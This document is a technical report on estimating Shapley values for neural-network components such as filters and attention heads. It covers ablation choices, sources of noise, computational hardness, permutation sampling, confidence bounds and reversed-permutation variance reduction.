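# Estimating Shapley values for neurons and attention heads by sampling, bandit search and regression

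## What the Shapley value of a neuron or attention head is, and why it must be estimated

The Shapley value of a part of a neural network is the average change in the network's performance when that part is added, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group should divide what its members earn together. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. Economists and political scientists were early users, and machine learning researchers later applied it to parts of trained networks. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, valued the filters of image classifiers, and Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, valued the attention heads of a multilingual language model. Both pairs of researchers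 wanted to find which parts improve a network's performance and which harm it. They estimated the values because an exact calculation needs more runs of the network than any computer could perform.

### Components, coalitions and the value function

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each with many units that work in parallel. In the simplest layers, each unit is a neuron, which outputs one number. Image networks mostly use convolutional filters, each of which scans the image for one pattern and outputs a map of where it occurs. A transformer, the design behind most language models, has several attention heads in each layer, each of which carries information from one word's position to another's. In this report, "component" means any of these units that is assigned a Shapley value. Let $N$ be the set of all components and $n$ their number.

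Ablation means switching a component off by replacing its output with a fixed value. Ghorbani and Zou hold a filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. Held and Yang multiply each head's output by a gate, which is 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it. Neither pair retrains the network afterwards, since even light retraining for every combination of components would take far too much computation.

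A coalition $S$ is the set of components left intact while all others are ablated. The value function $V$ assigns each coalition a score $V(S)$. Held and Yang use accuracy on 512 examples as the score, so one evaluation of $V$ takes 512 forward passes, each a run of the network on one input. The marginal contribution of component $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is the change in score from adding $i$, $V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)$.

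### The formula and its axioms

Suppose the components join an empty network one at a time, in an order $\pi$, and let $S_\pi^i$ be the set of components that come before $i$. The Shapley value averages the marginal contribution of $i$ over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[V(S_\pi^i\cup\{i\})-V(S_\pi^i)\right]$$

Many orders put the same coalition in front of $i$. A given coalition $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ ways, and the components after $i$ can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. Collecting these repeats turns the average over orders into a weighted sum over coalitions:

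$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\right]$$

The weight also equals $1/\left(n\binom{n-1}{|S|}\right)$, so each coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ receives a total weight of $1/n$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With 144 components, the single empty coalition has the same weight as all of the roughly $7\times10^{41}$ coalitions of size 72 combined. Half of the total weight falls on coalitions with fewer than half of the components, and a trained network may hardly function with so few.

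Why this average and no other? The usual answer is a set of four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gain in score from the empty coalition to the full network.
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value.
- Dummy player: a component that never changes the score receives zero.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two scores, a component's value is the sum of its values under each.

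The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four axioms. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state this theorem for games in general in *The Shapley Value*. (Shapley originally used three axioms, with the dummy condition included in efficiency, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*.) Ghorbani and Zou apply the original proof to networks. The proof starts with simple games in which a coalition scores 1 if it contains every member of a fixed set $R$ and 0 otherwise. In these games, the axioms imply that each member of $R$ gets $1/|R|$ and everyone else gets nothing. Any value function with $V(\emptyset)=0$ is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines the Shapley values for all such functions.

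The condition $V(\emptyset)=0$ deserves some care. In any one order the marginal contributions telescope, and their total is always the last score minus the first:

$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=V(N)-V(\emptyset)$$

Ghorbani and Zou write the sum of the Shapley values as $V(N)$, which is correct only if the fully ablated network scores zero. The error is small for Inception-v3, which sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. With every filter frozen, the network gives the same answer for every image and is right about 0.1% of the time. The error is larger for their second network, a SqueezeNet that classifies face photographs by gender. The test set is split 40–60 between the two classes, so the frozen network still scores 40% or 60%, depending on which class it predicts. The intact network scores 98.0%, so its filters' values sum to 58 or 38 percentage points. Held and Yang avoid this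 problem by measuring every score relative to the score with all heads removed. This does not change any component's value, because the constant they subtract cancels out of every marginal contribution.

### A small game with a redundant pair

As an example, suppose a network has three components, E, A and B. It scores 1/2 if E is present, plus another 1/2 if at least one of A and B is present, since A and B do the same job. The full network scores 1 and the empty one scores 0. The components can be added in six orders, and each row of the table gives their marginal contributions in one of those orders.

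| Order of joining | E | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| E, B, A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A, E, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B, E, A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A, B, E | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B, A, E | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The sum over coalitions gives the same result. A adds 1/2 to the empty coalition, which has weight 1/3, and 1/2 to the coalition of E alone, which has weight 1/6. It adds nothing to any coalition that contains B. The total is 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4.

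A simpler measure, which takes much less computation, is the drop in score when one component is removed from the full network. Removing E lowers the score by 1/2. Removing only A or only B doesn't lower it, because the other takes over. The measure therefore gives 1/2 to E and 0 to both A and B, which leaves half of the network's performance unattributed. Deleting both A and B because they scored zero would cut the network's score in half. This is redundancy, the case in which one component can do another's work. It is the main reason for wanting Shapley values, which also count the orders in which A is added before B.

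Removing components one at a time can also overstate their contributions. If two components score 1 together and 0 otherwise, removing either lowers the score by 1, so the two losses sum to twice the pair's score. The Shapley value gives each component 1/2.

Neither number is right for every purpose. A's Shapley value of 1/4 doesn't predict the loss from deleting A from the intact network, which is zero, as the single-deletion measure correctly shows. The Shapley value averages A's contribution over all coalitions, most of which nobody will ever deploy. It also gives a component little credit when it has many substitutes. With ten interchangeable copies of A instead of two, each would receive 1/20.

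Something like this seems to happen in real networks. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switched off filters at random during training with probability one half. The filters' values clustered more tightly around zero than in the ordinary network, and the network withstood the removal of almost half its filters, starting with the lowest-valued. Ghorbani and Zou wrote that the added robustness was presumably due to redundancy. Removing the 30 highest-valued filters still destroyed the network's performance, so dropout had not made every filter replaceable.

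Held and Yang also chose Shapley values because they have a sign, and a negative value marks a head that lowers the score on average. Earlier work ranked attention heads by the size of a gradient, which measures how strongly the network's error reacts to masking a head but not whether the error rises or falls, so harmful and useful heads can look alike.

### The cost of an exact answer

The three-component game has $2^3=8$ coalitions, few enough to check by hand, but each added component doubles the number. XLM-R Base, the language model that Held and Yang studied, has 144 attention heads and so $2^{144}$ coalitions, about $2.2\times10^{43}$. Evaluating them all at a billion per second would take about $7\times10^{26}$ years. The 17,216 filters that Ghorbani and Zou valued in Inception-v3 have $2^{17{,}216}$ coalitions, a number with 5,183 digits.

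Without some knowledge of how $V$ behaves, a method must evaluate every coalition to guarantee exact Shapley values. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues point out in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* that a small change in the score of any single coalition alters the Shapley value of every player.

Some games have a structure that makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, considered a game whose players are the nodes of a graph, where a coalition earns the total weight of the edges inside it. Each player's Shapley value is then half the total weight of its own edges, which takes a few additions to compute. They also considered weighted majority games, in which each player has a weight and a coalition scores 1 if it holds more than half of the total weight and 0 otherwise. They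 proved that computing Shapley values exactly in these games is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check.

Their proof uses the problem of counting how many subsets of a list of whole numbers add up to exactly half the total, which was already known to be #P-complete, even when all the solutions have the same size. The proof makes each number the weight of a player and adds one more player of weight 1. The added player turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when the coalition's weights add up to exactly half of the original total. Its Shapley value is therefore the number of solutions multiplied by a known constant, so anyone who could compute the value quickly could also count the solutions quickly. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) established comparable hardness for two more families of games,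 one based on packing a knapsack and one on satisfying logical formulas.

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, cite Deng and Papadimitriou for the claim that exact computation is NP-hard when nothing is known about the structure of $V$. The hardness of voting games carries over to neural networks because a weighted majority game is itself a tiny network, in which components with fixed outputs feed a single unit that switches on when their sum passes a threshold. So no exact method can be fast for all networks unless these counting problems are easy. This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network might still have structure that a method could exploit.

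Approximating the Shapley value is also hard if the error must be small relative to the value itself. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) notes in its review of earlier results that, in weighted majority games, even getting within a constant factor is intractable unless P = NP. Liben-Nowell and colleagues consider methods that can only query the scores of coalitions, which is usually all one can do with a trained network. They prove that no such method running in polynomial time, randomized or not, can reliably tell whether a player's value is zero, even in games where adding players never lowers the score.

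This result doesn't rule out useful estimates. Its proof compares two games that differ only in the score of a single coalition containing half the players. The player's value is zero in one game and $1/\left(n\binom{n-1}{n/2}\right)$ in the other, which for 144 players is about $10^{-44}$, a difference too small to matter in a study of attention heads. Keeping the error below a fixed size, such as a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, is much easier, and random sampling can do it. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) developed a polynomial-time method of this kind in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*.

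### Bias and variance

An estimator is a rule that turns a limited number of evaluations into a guess $\hat\phi_i$ at the true value $\phi_i$. Its expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i]-\phi_i\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)$$

The first part is the square of the bias, which is the error that averaging more samples does not remove. The second is the variance, the spread of the estimate over repeated runs, which shrinks as more samples are taken. An estimator that averages $M$ independent marginal contributions of each component, drawn with the correct weights, has no bias. Kolpaczki and colleagues give its expected squared error for component $i$ as $\sigma_i^2/M$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of that component's marginal contributions.

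The number of random orders needed depends on the component as well as the accuracy wanted. In the small game, A contributes 1/2 or 0 with equal probability in a random order, so its contributions have mean 1/4 and variance 1/16. The average over $M$ random orders has a typical error of $1/(4\sqrt{M})$. Getting the typical error down to 0.01 takes 625 orders, and getting it down to 0.001 takes 62,500. E contributes 1/2 in every order, so a single order gives its value exactly.

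As an estimator of A's Shapley value, one-at-a-time removal has zero variance, because it returns 0 on every run, and a bias of −1/4, which repetition doesn't change. A single random order also has a typical error of 1/4, and averaging two orders reduces it.

In practice, bias is more awkward than variance because repeated runs do not expose it. "Owen sampling", a method proposed in 2021, estimates Shapley values by adding components to a coalition independently, with a probability that varies from 0 to 1. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026), in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, explain why it is biased and propose unbiased replacements. For attention heads, Held and Yang identified the same set of harmful heads in three separate runs, which is good evidence of small variance. But in all three runs they stopped removing heads in each order once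 fewer than half remained. They did this deliberately, to bias the estimates towards a head's effect in a mostly intact network, and any further run with the same stopping rule would share that bias.

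## Defining the game by its components, ablation, metric and data

Before sampling any coalitions, a researcher has to define the value function by choosing which components take part, what replaces the output of an ablated component, how to score the network, and which examples to score it on. These choices determine the Shapley values that sampling converges to, the number of forward passes in each evaluation, and the noise in its result.

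### Components

Components outside the set $N$ stay intact in every coalition. In Held and Yang's game, only attention heads are players, so even the empty coalition keeps the feed-forward layers, which process each word's position separately. Adding those layers as players would also change the heads' Shapley values.

Dividing a model into smaller components increases the number of evaluations needed. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, split the language model GPT-2 into 64,512 weight vectors, compared with its 144 attention heads. A full permutation walk removes every component once, so it takes about 450 times as many evaluations with weight vectors as with heads. For a larger model, Phi-2, Shah and his coauthors grouped the weight vectors in tens, which left 55,552 components.

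Finer components also have smaller values, because the total they share stays the same. Inception-v3's accuracy of about 74%, divided among 17,216 filters, averages 0.00004 per filter. XLM-R's 84.1% on English test sentences, divided among 144 heads, averages at most 0.006 per head. The noise shrinks more slowly than the values. If a component affects a hundredth as many answers, the standard deviation of its measured effect falls only about tenfold.

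### Ablation

Ghorbani and Zou chose mean ablation so that the next layer still receives a signal of the usual average size. Zeroing, which Held and Yang used, remains common for heads. For example, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroes heads and scores each one by the change in accuracy. Zeroing needs no preparation, whereas mean ablation needs one run over a reference set to compute the means. After that, both take the same compute per evaluation.

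The main concern with either method is that the network was trained with all its components working. Once some are ablated, later layers receive inputs unlike those in training, and part of the drop in accuracy may come from that mismatch. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of ablation, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input, and it is the only effect that a measure of the component's importance should capture. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or produce incoherent activations.

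Li and Janson estimated the size of the spoofing effect in GPT-2 small on a task of completing sentences with the right name. They replaced each attention head and feed-forward block with a constant trained to increase the loss as little as possible, a method they call optimal ablation. Zero, the mean and the trained constant all carry no information about the current input, so any extra loss from zero or the mean must come from spoofing. For the median component, the trained constant caused only 11.1% of the loss from zeroing and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, so most of the apparent importance under both common methods came from the replacement value. These figures come from ablating one component at a time, while a Shapley calculation may ablate dozens or thousands at once.

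In transformers, mean ablation usually does less damage than zero ablation. Every head adds its output to a running total that feeds all later layers, so zeroing even an irrelevant head shifts their input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this explanation and reports that a reduced model needed more components to keep its performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zeroing significantly less damaging than mean ablation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One possible reason is that many such networks clip negative outputs to zero, so their later layers often receive zeros. Ghorbani and Zou prefer mean ablation, but their networks are also convolutional, so this choice needs testing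 in each network.

This problem especially affects Shapley values because half of their weight falls on coalitions with fewer than half of the components. Mean ablation preserves each output's average, but there may be no real image for which thousands of outputs all take their average values at once. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero ablation typically takes a network outside its training distribution unless training randomly switched off layers. Sampling more permutations doesn't help, because $V$ includes the behaviour of these broken networks. Shah and colleagues ablate only 2.5% to 10% of components at a time, which keeps the network closer to its normal state, but the resulting scores are not Shapley values.

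The replacement also determines what counts as a contribution. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the reference data and preserves what is constant. A head that writes the same output for every input therefore has a Shapley value of exactly zero under mean ablation, but it may have a large one under zero ablation if later layers rely on that output. Because zero is an arbitrary value to the model, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, and Shapley studies could do the same.

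Other replacements add cost or noise:

- Optimal constants need training. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, this takes up to 1,000 steps of 20 examples per component. For 144 heads, that is up to 2.88 million forward passes, plus as many backward ones, before sampling starts. Each constant also suits a component ablated alone, and may not suit it in a half-empty coalition.
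- Resample ablation copies the component's output from another, randomly chosen input. The copied output is one that the network really produces, but the score now depends on which input supplied it, which adds variance. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package that can assign Shapley values to a model's input features, has a similar trade-off: drawing more replacement values per example makes the estimates more stable and the calculation slower.
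- Pattern-preserving ablation runs each input through the intact model first and records where every head attends, then reuses that record in the ablated run. This doubles the forward passes unless the researcher stores the records for later coalitions. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) obtained similar results from this method and plain zeroing.

### Metric

Accuracy reflects a component's effect on an example only if the answer changes between right and wrong. If removing a head lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy may stay the same, but the log-probability falls by 0.41. Shah and colleagues use another continuous score, the margin between the network's raw output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class. In classification, one forward pass gives all three metrics. When a language model writes free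 text, measuring accuracy takes a forward pass for every generated word or word fragment, while computing the log-probability of a known answer takes only one.

A continuous metric isn't always less noisy, though. Log-probability has no lower limit, and a heavily ablated network can give a wrong answer nearly all the probability. One example on which the right answer has a probability of one in a million contributes −13.8 to the total, as much as 138 examples at −0.1 each. A change in accuracy always lies between −1 and 1, which provides the known range that the confidence bounds in Ghorbani and Zou's and Held and Yang's methods require. The plain probability of the right answer is a compromise, since it is continuous and lies between 0 and 1.

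Log-probability and accuracy also measure different things. A component that only increases the network's confidence in answers it already gets right has a positive value under log-probability and zero under accuracy. This is a good reason to use accuracy when studying which heads cause mistakes, even if it needs more samples.

### Noise from the examples

Ghorbani and Zou measure accuracy on random batches of 128 images, so the smallest change a single evaluation can show is 1/128, or about 0.008. This is 78 times the tolerance of 0.0001 they use to separate the top filters from the rest. An average over many batches can show differences as small as the tolerance, because a small effect occasionally changes whether one image is classified correctly.

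The number of batches needed depends on whether the two networks in a marginal contribution, one with the component and one without, are evaluated on the same images. Suppose both classify 74% of images correctly and they disagree on 1%, half in each direction. On a shared batch of 128 images, the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01/128}\approx0.009$. On two separate batches it is $\sqrt{2\times0.74\times0.26/128}\approx0.055$, because one batch may contain harder images than the other. Reducing the typical error from sampling images to 0.0001 takes about 7,800 shared batches or 300,000 pairs of separate ones.

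Using one batch for a whole permutation walk means that each comparison in the walk evaluates both coalitions on the same examples. Ghorbani and Zou describe drawing a batch "at each iteration", meaning each walk, which has this effect. But in the same appendix they also describe each computation of $V$ as using 128 random images, which could mean a new batch every time, and that would bring back the larger error.

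Even with shared batches, an estimate varies for two reasons: the coalition that happens to precede the component, and the examples that happen to be in the batch. Let $\sigma_i^2$ again be the variance of component $i$'s marginal contributions, as it would be with unlimited data. Let $\tau_i^2$ be the variance from example to example within one order, averaged over orders. With $M$ independent walks and a new batch of $m$ examples for each, the estimate has variance

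$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\sigma_i^2+\frac{\tau_i^2}{m}\right)$$

A larger batch reduces only the second term, the example term. In the small game with the redundant pair, $\sigma_A^2=1/16$. If A's contribution of 1/2 means that half of the images change from wrong to right, then $\tau_A^2=1/8$. With 128 images per walk, the coalition term is 64 times the example term, so a larger batch would add computation but barely reduce the variance.

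For a fixed number of image passes per component, $T=Mm$, where $M$ is the number of walks and $m$ the number of images per walk, the variance is $(m\sigma_i^2+\tau_i^2)/T$, which is lowest at $m=1$. In the small game, using one image per walk and 128 times as many walks cuts the variance about 43-fold for the same number of passes. SAGE, which assigns Shapley values to a model's input features, already pairs each random permutation with one data point, as *iSAGE* (2023) describes. Hardware runs batches more efficiently than single examples, but a program can give each example in a batch its own coalition. Using one image per walk doesn't suit methods that end a walk when accuracy falls below a threshold, because accuracy on one image is either 0 or 1.

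These batch estimates are unbiased because of the additivity axiom. Accuracy on a set of examples is the average of the accuracies on each one, so a component's Shapley value on the set is the average of its values on the individual examples. This doesn't hold for metrics that aren't averages over examples, such as the F1 score, which combines error rates in a ratio.

Held and Yang instead use a fixed set of 512 examples. Sampling more permutations brings the estimates closer to each head's value on those examples, but it doesn't reduce the gap between that value and the head's value for the whole population. If a head's value varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical gap is $0.1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.004$, similar in size to the average head's value. Within a single study, this error behaves like bias, and detecting it requires a second set of examples. Ghorbani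 and Zou draw their batches from a pool of 25,000 images, which has the same limitation but makes the typical gap about seven times smaller.

### From marginal contributions to forward passes

Papers report compute as samples, iterations, evaluations or forward passes, and these units differ by large factors. A "sample" usually means one marginal contribution. Measuring one separately takes two evaluations, or $2m$ forward passes. A permutation walk needs fewer evaluations per contribution because the score after one removal is also the score before the next. A full walk yields $n$ marginal contributions from $n+1$ evaluations, so $M$ walks take $M(n+1)m$ forward passes. The table gives the compute for one complete walk, without the shortcuts that both studies used.

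| | XLM-R heads (Held and Yang) | Inception-v3 filters (Ghorbani and Zou) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, $n$ | 144 | 17,216 |
| Examples per evaluation, $m$ | 512 | 128 |
| Smallest change in accuracy | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Evaluations per walk, $n+1$ | 145 | 17,217 |
| Forward passes per walk | 74,240 | 2,203,776 |

The scores of the full and empty networks can be computed once and reused if every walk uses the same examples, but they have to be recomputed if each walk uses a new batch.

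Ghorbani and Zou's total shows how easily units of computation get mixed up. They ran 3,000 iterations and stopped most of them before removing 1,500 filters, which gives at most about 4.5 million evaluations. They report ten times as many forward passes, around 45 million. If each of the 128 images in an evaluation counts as a forward pass, the total is about 576 million. They compare their figure with 46 million gradient computations for neuron conductance, which scores neurons by gradients, and conclude that the two methods require about the same amount of computation. Their running times on the same cluster are better evidence for this: 21 hours for their method and 19 for conductance.

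### Shapley scores from other games

Some scores called "Shapley" or "SHAP" involve no ablation. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) measure how widely each head of a language model spreads its attention while the model answers a question. They train a logistic regression classifier to predict from these measurements whether the answer is correct, then compute SHAP values (Shapley values that explain a model's predictions) for the classifier. The players are the classifier's inputs, and every head stays switched on.

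Such a value shows how much a head's attention spread helps to predict errors. If a failure in an earlier layer causes a head to spread its attention widely, the head could score highly even though removing it would change nothing. A head the model needs would score zero if its spread never varied. Ostmeier and colleagues find the largest values in the middle layers, which is evidence about where signs of a wrong answer appear but doesn't show which heads produce the right ones.

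An experiment can test whether such a ranking predicts the effect of ablation. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) also takes SHAP values for heads from a classifier, but then zeroes up to 800 of the highest-ranked, lowest-ranked and near-zero heads. It compares the effects with those of zeroing random heads.

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) defines a coalition's score as the joint entropy of its heads, which measures how varied their combined behaviour is. Bouchaffra records which positions each head attends to most on 500 mathematics problems, and uses only the entropies of single heads and of pairs within a layer. A head's score is its own entropy plus half of its mutual information with each of the other heads, which measures how much two heads' behaviour overlaps.

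The plus sign contradicts the paper's general formula, which gives a minus sign for pairs. If two heads always behave identically and each has entropy $H$, their joint entropy is also $H$, so each has a Shapley value of $H/2$. The printed formula gives each $3H/2$. It therefore raises the scores of redundant heads, so removing the lowest-scored heads would tend to keep duplicates.

The number of examples causes a second problem. Nearly all the pairs in the first layer of the language model BERT have a mutual information of about 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as high redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the maximum entropy possible with 500 examples. Pairs reach this value whenever every example produces a different pattern in every head, whether or not the heads have the same function. Pruning by these scores still had some success in GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scored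 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while random removal raised it to about 38.0. At pruning rates up to about 12%, random removal sometimes did better.

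## Sampling permutations

The method in Castro, Gómez and Tejada's *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* estimates each component's Shapley value by averaging its marginal contributions over a random sample of orders instead of all $n!$. The idea goes back at least to 1960, when Mann and Shapley used random sampling to study voting power in the US electoral college, as Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021).

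### The procedure

Saavedra-Nieves (2022), in *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*, gives the method in three steps. Written as permutation walks, they are:

1. Draw $M$ orders at random. Every order is equally likely each time, so the same one can come up twice.
2. For each order, start from the empty coalition and add the components one at a time, evaluating $V$ after each addition. The change in $V$ is the marginal contribution of the component just added.
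3. Average each component's $M$ marginal contributions.

Because consecutive contributions share a score, a complete walk takes only $n+1$ evaluations, about half as many as measuring the $n$ contributions separately.

The estimate is unbiased. In a random order, the coalition before component $i$ is $S$ with probability $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$, which is the weight of $S$ in the Shapley formula. The expected contribution of $i$ in each walk is therefore $\phi_i$, and so is the expected value of its average over walks. Contributions within a walk depend on each other, but this doesn't affect their expected values.

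The contributions in any order add up to $V(N)-V(\emptyset)$, so the estimates have the right total after a single walk. The total is therefore a useful check for programming errors but not of accuracy, because the errors in the individual estimates always sum to zero.

### Standard error

Write $\Delta_i(\pi)$ for component $i$'s marginal contribution in a random order $\pi$, with variance $\sigma_i^2$ as before. The orders are independent, so the variances add:

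$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\mathrm{Var}\left(\Delta_i(\pi_t)\right)=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{M}$$

The standard error, the typical size of the error, is the square root of the variance, $\sigma_i/\sqrt{M}$. Halving it takes four times as many walks. In practice $\sigma_i$ is unknown, so the sample standard deviation $s_i$ of the recorded contributions replaces it. If each walk uses a new batch of examples, $s_i$ also includes the noise from the examples.

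In the small game from earlier, with the essential component E and the redundant pair A and B, E's contribution never varies, while A's has a standard deviation of 0.25. Estimating A's value with a standard error of 0.01 therefore takes $(0.25/0.01)^2=625$ walks, or 2,500 evaluations. The formula doesn't contain $n$, so a head with the same standard deviation in a network of 144 heads would also need 625 walks. Sampling is unnecessary in the small game, which has only eight coalitions, but an exact calculation is impossible for the 144 heads.

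A's variance comes entirely from B. A would add 1/2 in every order if B were absent, but with B present, its contribution depends on which of the two comes first. If $k$ interchangeable components do the same job, each adds 1/2 only when it comes before all the others, which has probability $1/k$. The standard deviation divided by the Shapley value is then $\sqrt{k-1}$. Estimating a component's value to within a typical error of 10% therefore takes 100 walks with two copies and 900 with ten. Redundancy is the main reason for using Shapley values, but it also increases the number of walks needed to estimate them. Components that work only in combination cause the same problem, because whichever comes last gets all the credit in that order.

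### How many walks a guarantee takes

A standard error describes a typical error, but a researcher may want a guarantee that the error is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The usual shortcut is to assume that the average of many contributions is normally distributed, which gives $M=(1.96\,\sigma_i/\varepsilon)^2$ for 95% confidence.

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object that Castro, Gómez and Tejada's confidence interval rests on this assumption, which is exactly true only as $M$ goes to infinity. With finitely many walks the interval has an extra error of unknown size. They propose two inequalities that hold for any $M$. Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance and requires $M\ge\sigma_i^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range $r$, the gap between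 the largest and smallest possible contribution:

$$M\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Their objection matters most for components that rarely contribute. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score in one order out of a hundred and nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is 0.01. There is a 37% chance that 100 walks all give zero. The sample standard deviation is then zero too, and the normal approximation gives a value of zero with an estimated error of zero.

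The empirical Bernstein inequality uses both the measured standard deviation and the range. In one standard version, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\le s_i\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{M}}+\frac{3r\ln(3/\delta)}{M}$$

The first term, the variance term, shrinks like the standard error. The second, the range term, allows for rare large contributions that the sample may have missed. For the head with 100 zeros, the variance term is zero but the range term is still about 0.25 if $r=2$, so the inequality correctly gives almost no information about the value.

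The table gives the number of walks each method needs for an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, assuming the sample standard deviation equals the true one. A change in accuracy can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a researcher who knows nothing else has to use $r=2$. The last column is for a head whose contributions have a standard deviation of only 0.02.

| Method | A, with $r=1/2$ | A, with $r=2$ | Head with $\sigma=0.02$, $r=2$ |
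|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2,401 | 2,401 | 16 |
| Chebyshev, variance known | 12,500 | 12,500 | 80 |
| Hoeffding | 4,612 | 73,778 | 73,778 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 6,287 | 9,389 | 2,758 |

For A, Hoeffding's inequality requires fewer walks than Bernstein's only when the researcher knows the exact range. Half of A's contributions lie at one end of that range and half at the other, so their variance is the largest possible, $r^2/4$, and measuring it brings no benefit. When the assumed range is much wider than the actual spread, as it usually is for accuracy, Bernstein's inequality requires far fewer walks. The limit of $r^2/4$ is Popoviciu's inequality, which Saavedra-Nieves uses to show that when only the range is known, Hoeffding's inequality requires fewer walks than Chebyshev's for any $\delta$ up to 0.23.

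Even so, a guarantee for the head in the last column takes about 170 times as many walks as the normal approximation. Nearly all of the difference comes from the range term, which stays larger than the variance term until about 184,000 walks. The normal approximation gives sixteen walks, which is too few for the approximation to be trusted, so a realistic number lies between sixteen and the number needed for the guarantee.

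All of these figures apply to one component. To bound the errors of all $n$ components at once, *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) adds up their separate chances of failure, which means replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/n$. The number of walks then grows only logarithmically with $n$, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm and each walk provides a sample for every component. At 95% confidence, the number of walks Hoeffding's inequality requires rises 2.3-fold for 144 heads and 3.6-fold for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3. Bounding the square root of the summed squared errors by the same $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of walks by a further factor of $n$.

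### Reversed permutations

A simple way to reduce the variance is to follow each random walk with a second one in the reverse order. This is a form of antithetic sampling, which draws samples in pairs whose errors tend to cancel. Component A comes before B in exactly one of the two orders, so it contributes 1/2 in one walk and 0 in the other, and the average is always 1/4. A single pair of walks gives the exact values of all three components, whereas 625 independent walks left a typical error of 0.01 for A.

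Averaging over a permutation and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values for any game in which components interact only in pairs. The score of a coalition is then a sum of one term $a_i$ for each member and one term $b_{ij}$ for each pair of members. Component $i$'s marginal contribution is $a_i$ plus the $b_{ij}$ of every component $j$ already present. Each $j$ comes before $i$ in exactly one of the two orders, so the average is $a_i+\frac12\sum_j b_{ij}$, which is the Shapley value. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove this formally in *Shapley Values*, confirming a statement in the SHAP software manual. Deng and Papadimitriou's graph game, in which each player receives half the weight of its edges, is one such game.

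Interactions among three or more components weaken the effect. With $K$ pairs of walks, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{2K}(1+\rho_i)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between component $i$'s contributions in an order and in its reverse. For $k$ interchangeable components, $\rho_i=-1/(k-1)$. Reversal removes all of the variance with two copies, half of it with three, and only 11% with ten.

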